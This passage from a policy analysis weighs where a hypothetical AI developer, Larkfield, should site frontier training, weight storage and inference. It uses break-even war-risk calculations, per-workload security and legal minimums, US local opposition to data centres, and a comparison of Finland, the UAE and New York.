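Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe their conclusions as tentative and trust the trends more than the exact figures. Their ranking puts an autocracy first even though they favour democratic hosts, which is some reason to believe the ranking. They also found that 5% more revenue would add about 8.5% to a site's value. A 5% error in an owner's forecast of future prices could therefore matter more than the cost of waiting a year for a better host.

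### When the faster site loses its advantage

A year's head start is worth $543 million only if the site survives to earn it. Let *p* be the added chance, over twelve years, that the faster site becomes a total loss. The slower site is the better investment when

*p* × $10,000 million > $543 million

which means when *p* is above about 5.4%. Spread evenly over twelve years, that is

1 − (1 − 0.054)^(1/12) ≈ 0.5% a year

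or roughly one chance in 200. Only the difference between the two sites counts. If the English site had a 0.2% yearly chance of total loss, the Emirati site would lose its advantage above about 0.7%.

Insurance prices give a rough idea of the risk in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of war cover there cost $5 million after the fighting began, nineteen times the earlier price. The price therefore rose from about 0.26% of the insured sum to 5%. If those policies ran for a year, the pre-war price was below the break-even point and the wartime price was far above it. Insurers add a profit and also pay for partial damage, so their prices overstate the chance of total loss. Prices from the first weeks of a war are also a poor guide to risk over twelve years. But the Emirati site would fall back below the break-even point only if the wartime price overstated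 the long-run risk more than tenfold.

The calculation doesn't discount a loss by when it happens, includes only total losses, and leaves out harm to anyone except the owner. The table relaxes each of these simplifications and then changes the value of speed.

| Assumption | Break-even over twelve years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| A loss takes only the income still to come, discounted at 6% | 11% | 1.0% |
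| Each incident destroys half the value | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| Each incident also does $10 billion of harm to the public | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| The slower host is 3 months behind | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| The slower host is 18 months behind | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| A year's lead is worth another $1 billion to the developer | 15.4% | 1.4% |

A missile strike in year eleven does less financial damage than one in year one because the site has already earned most of its income. The second row assumes equal income in each of the twelve years and none afterwards. This favors the faster site, because in the Carnegie figures some of the value comes after year twelve, and an earlier loss would destroy that too. The $10 billion is also net of chip costs. If the owner had already spent $5 billion, a total loss on opening day would cost $15 billion, and the break-even point would fall to 3.6%, or about 0.3% a year.

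**Partial losses.** Incidents that destroy half the value raise the break-even point, but they are also likelier than total losses. It is better to multiply each kind of loss by its chance and add the results. Take a 2% chance of total loss and a 15% chance of a year's closure soon after opening, when the site would be earning about $200 million a month:

(0.02 × $10,000 million) + (0.15 × $2,400 million) = $560 million

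This is slightly more than the head start is worth, although the chance of total loss is well under 5.4%. A long closure is a realistic risk, since Amazon was still repairing Gulf data centres six months after the March strikes.

**Public harms.** If spies stole Larkfield's weights and used them to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in choosing the site. The $10 billion in the table is invented, and nobody has a good estimate. But any such harm lowers the break-even point, so a government should refuse some sites that a company would rationally accept, even if both agree about the risks. A government can't use these figures to work out how much lower its break-even point should be.

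### Minimum conditions for each kind of work

*The choice of locations for data centres and AI* (2025), a review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, finds that the most important location factors depend on what a data centre is used for, and that no country is best on every factor. Brookings similarly expects the risks to vary with the workload, the operator and the host's strategic alignment. The conditions below are one proposal, based on the threats to each kind of work. The security levels come from RAND's five-level scale.

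| Work | Legal minimum | Security minimum | Oversight minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Courts that can quickly stop officials from seizing a site, and officials who obey them | Level 4, in a building designed to reach level 5; air defence; another cluster that can take over | Inspectors who can count chips and check training runs; protection for staff who report problems |
| Weight storage | The same, with the keys in another country | Level 4, with no connection to outside networks | A record of every copy and everyone who opens one |
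| Research inference | The same as training | The same as training if it runs the best unreleased model | Regular reports to a regulator on internal use |
| Customer inference with an older model | A way to challenge official demands for data, or no customer data stored at the site | Level 3, a limit on outgoing data, and a second site in another country | Incident reports to regulators where the customers live |

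The minimum for training has to start at level 4 because no developer is known to have reached level 5, and a minimum that every site fails can't help anyone choose between sites.

The legal column is a narrow test of a country's values. It covers courts and officials, because their conduct affects the machines, but not elections. A country could therefore pass without being a democracy, though most countries whose officials reliably obey their courts are democracies.

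Commercial incentives may push developers the other way. In Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*, Stanislav Kazanov of the software company Innowise predicts that systems answering American users will stay close to them, while training is more likely to move abroad, perhaps to Malaysia, India, Canada or Mexico. Training can happen anywhere, so this makes sense if only speed and cost matter. But it would send the work with the strictest security needs to new foreign sites and keep the less sensitive work in the United States.

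### Voters against data centres

The Carnegie timeline starts at approval, which became much harder to get in the United States in 2026. About three-quarters of voters in the November elections opposed a new data centre in their community, according to a poll in WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. In a summer survey, about six in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, wanted to limit the number of new data centres. Most were very concerned about electricity prices or water supplies near the sites.

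By 20 November, voters had also favoured limits in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions*, an opinion article, counts 41 measures in ten states, with voters favouring limits in all but one. Measures probably reach the ballot mainly where opponents are organised, so the national polls are better evidence of what most Americans think.

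Even before the elections, the opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Emphasize Community Involvement in Data Center Decisions* (2026). Sunnucks cites a Goldman Sachs analysis finding that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres.

State governments of both parties have responded. In July, New York's Democratic governor signed a moratorium of up to a year on permits for new large data centres, the first statewide one according to the Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*. On 3 August, the Republican governor of Texas, the Carnegie paper's example of a welcoming state, announced a moratorium until regulators had audited the state's data centres, according to The New Republic's *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*

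A project blocked from the start of New York's moratorium could wait 12 months and then take another 24 to build. The total of 36 months is two more than the British estimate, and neither figure includes ordinary planning time. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking, a one-year delay drops the United States from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

The Atlantic Council article warns that the United States could lose its lead in AI this way, and blames China, Russia and Iran for stirring up some of the opposition. Foreign campaigns may have added to the opposition, but they can hardly explain why three-quarters of voters share it. The article accepts that worries about land, water and energy are legitimate. Developers also face delays that voters didn't cause. AGSI notes that imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and that new federal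 restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the wait.

On 19 November the Senate passed a bill to speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines and to make data centres pay for the energy they use. The bill might shorten the 24 months, but it would do little for a site that its neighbours have rejected. Trump advised communities to bargain for lower bills, money for teachers or direct payments. That could win over some residents, but not those who don't want to live beside a data centre.

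Local opposition creates a problem for anyone who favours democratic hosts. The power to refuse a data centre is part of what makes a country democratic, but using it slows construction. The UAE is fast partly because its officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI first. But a democracy could cut permitting delays without ignoring its citizens. Texas took less than two weeks in January 2025 to grant a permit for the gas turbines at Stargate Abilene, a large OpenAI site, and Finland saves time by handling several permits at once.

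### The case for building with partners

Developers can respond to opposition at home by building abroad. In *The Answer to America’s Data Center Problem* (Just Security, 30 November), Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) propose global partnerships as the solution. They also argue that American technology companies and elected officials must rebuild trust in AI at home for the country to keep its edge over China. In *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, published earlier in Just Security, Purvis and Razzouk (2026) urged governments everywhere to pursue cross-border AI partnerships.

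Companies were already looking abroad. The day after the elections, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data centre investment in Malaysia. According to Sunnucks, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing describes a global search for sites to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States.

Partnerships would add sites, so losing any one of them would matter less. They would not protect developers from Trump's proposed tax on foreign data centres, and they could make the tax more popular if voters thought jobs were leaving the country. The two halves of the Just Security argument therefore depend on each other, because an American government that has lost public support for AI might be unable to keep its promises to partners.

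Residents of partner countries may object too. *No Data Centers in Anyone's Backyard* (Ramachandran and Sabhikhi, 2026) argues that stopping American sites achieves little if companies move them to poorer countries where protest is harder. Its main example is Google's planned data centre in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The project's promoters advertised 188,000 jobs, but journalists found the real figure was 1,225. The government refused to release its agreement with the companies, and police asked the social network X to restrict a post sharing a petition against the project.

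The break-even calculation leaves out this public harm, and a national democracy score can also miss it because the score describes a whole country. A developer could ask more narrowly whether people who live near the site can read the agreement, object to it and sometimes win. Residents of a New York community probably can, but the evidence from Andhra Pradesh suggests that residents there cannot.

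### Finland, the UAE and New York

The table applies the minimum conditions to a Nordic democracy, a Gulf monarchy and an American state with strong local opposition.

| Work | Finland | UAE | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training and research inference | Yes, with air defence and another cluster elsewhere | No | Yes in principle, but no permits for new large sites until the moratorium ends |
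| Weight storage | Yes | No | Yes |
| Customer inference with an older model | Yes | Yes, if the site stores no customer data and another country can take over | Yes, on existing sites |

**Finland** meets the legal conditions easily. According to Eurasia Review, its regulators have also penalised Google for clearing land too early at a €13 billion project, which suggests that environmental rules bind even the largest investors. Its weaknesses are a long border with Russia, shortages of transmission capacity, and exposure to Trump's threatened tax on foreign data centres.

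Choosing Finland over the UAE gives up only a modest advantage. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, Finland ranks above an American site that opens a year late, so the UAE's lead over Finland must be less than 9%. If a site in the UAE had about a 0.8% higher chance of total loss each year, that would cancel the lead, even before counting any effect of the war.

**The UAE** fails the legal minimum for training because no Emirati court has shown that it would stop the government from entering a site. Iranian drones are a separate reason for caution. Neither rules out customer inference with an older model, because a seizure would expose less and another site could take over. Larkfield could therefore keep serving the Gulf from Abu Dhabi.

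**New York** has strong courts and is far from any likely missile attack, though a site there would not protect Larkfield from federal government pressure. Its main problem is timing, but storing weights avoids this because a few copies of a 2-terabyte file fit in a small secure room and don't need a new large data centre.

Larkfield should therefore decline both its original offers if it can get a Finnish site. England would meet the same legal conditions, but it ranks below Finland in the Carnegie model, and its industrial electricity costs about three times the American price. Larkfield could train in Finland, keep a sealed backup in New York and convert the Abu Dhabi building to customer inference. It would have reason to reconsider training in the UAE if an Emirati court ruled against a ministry in a dispute over a data centre and the ministry obeyed.
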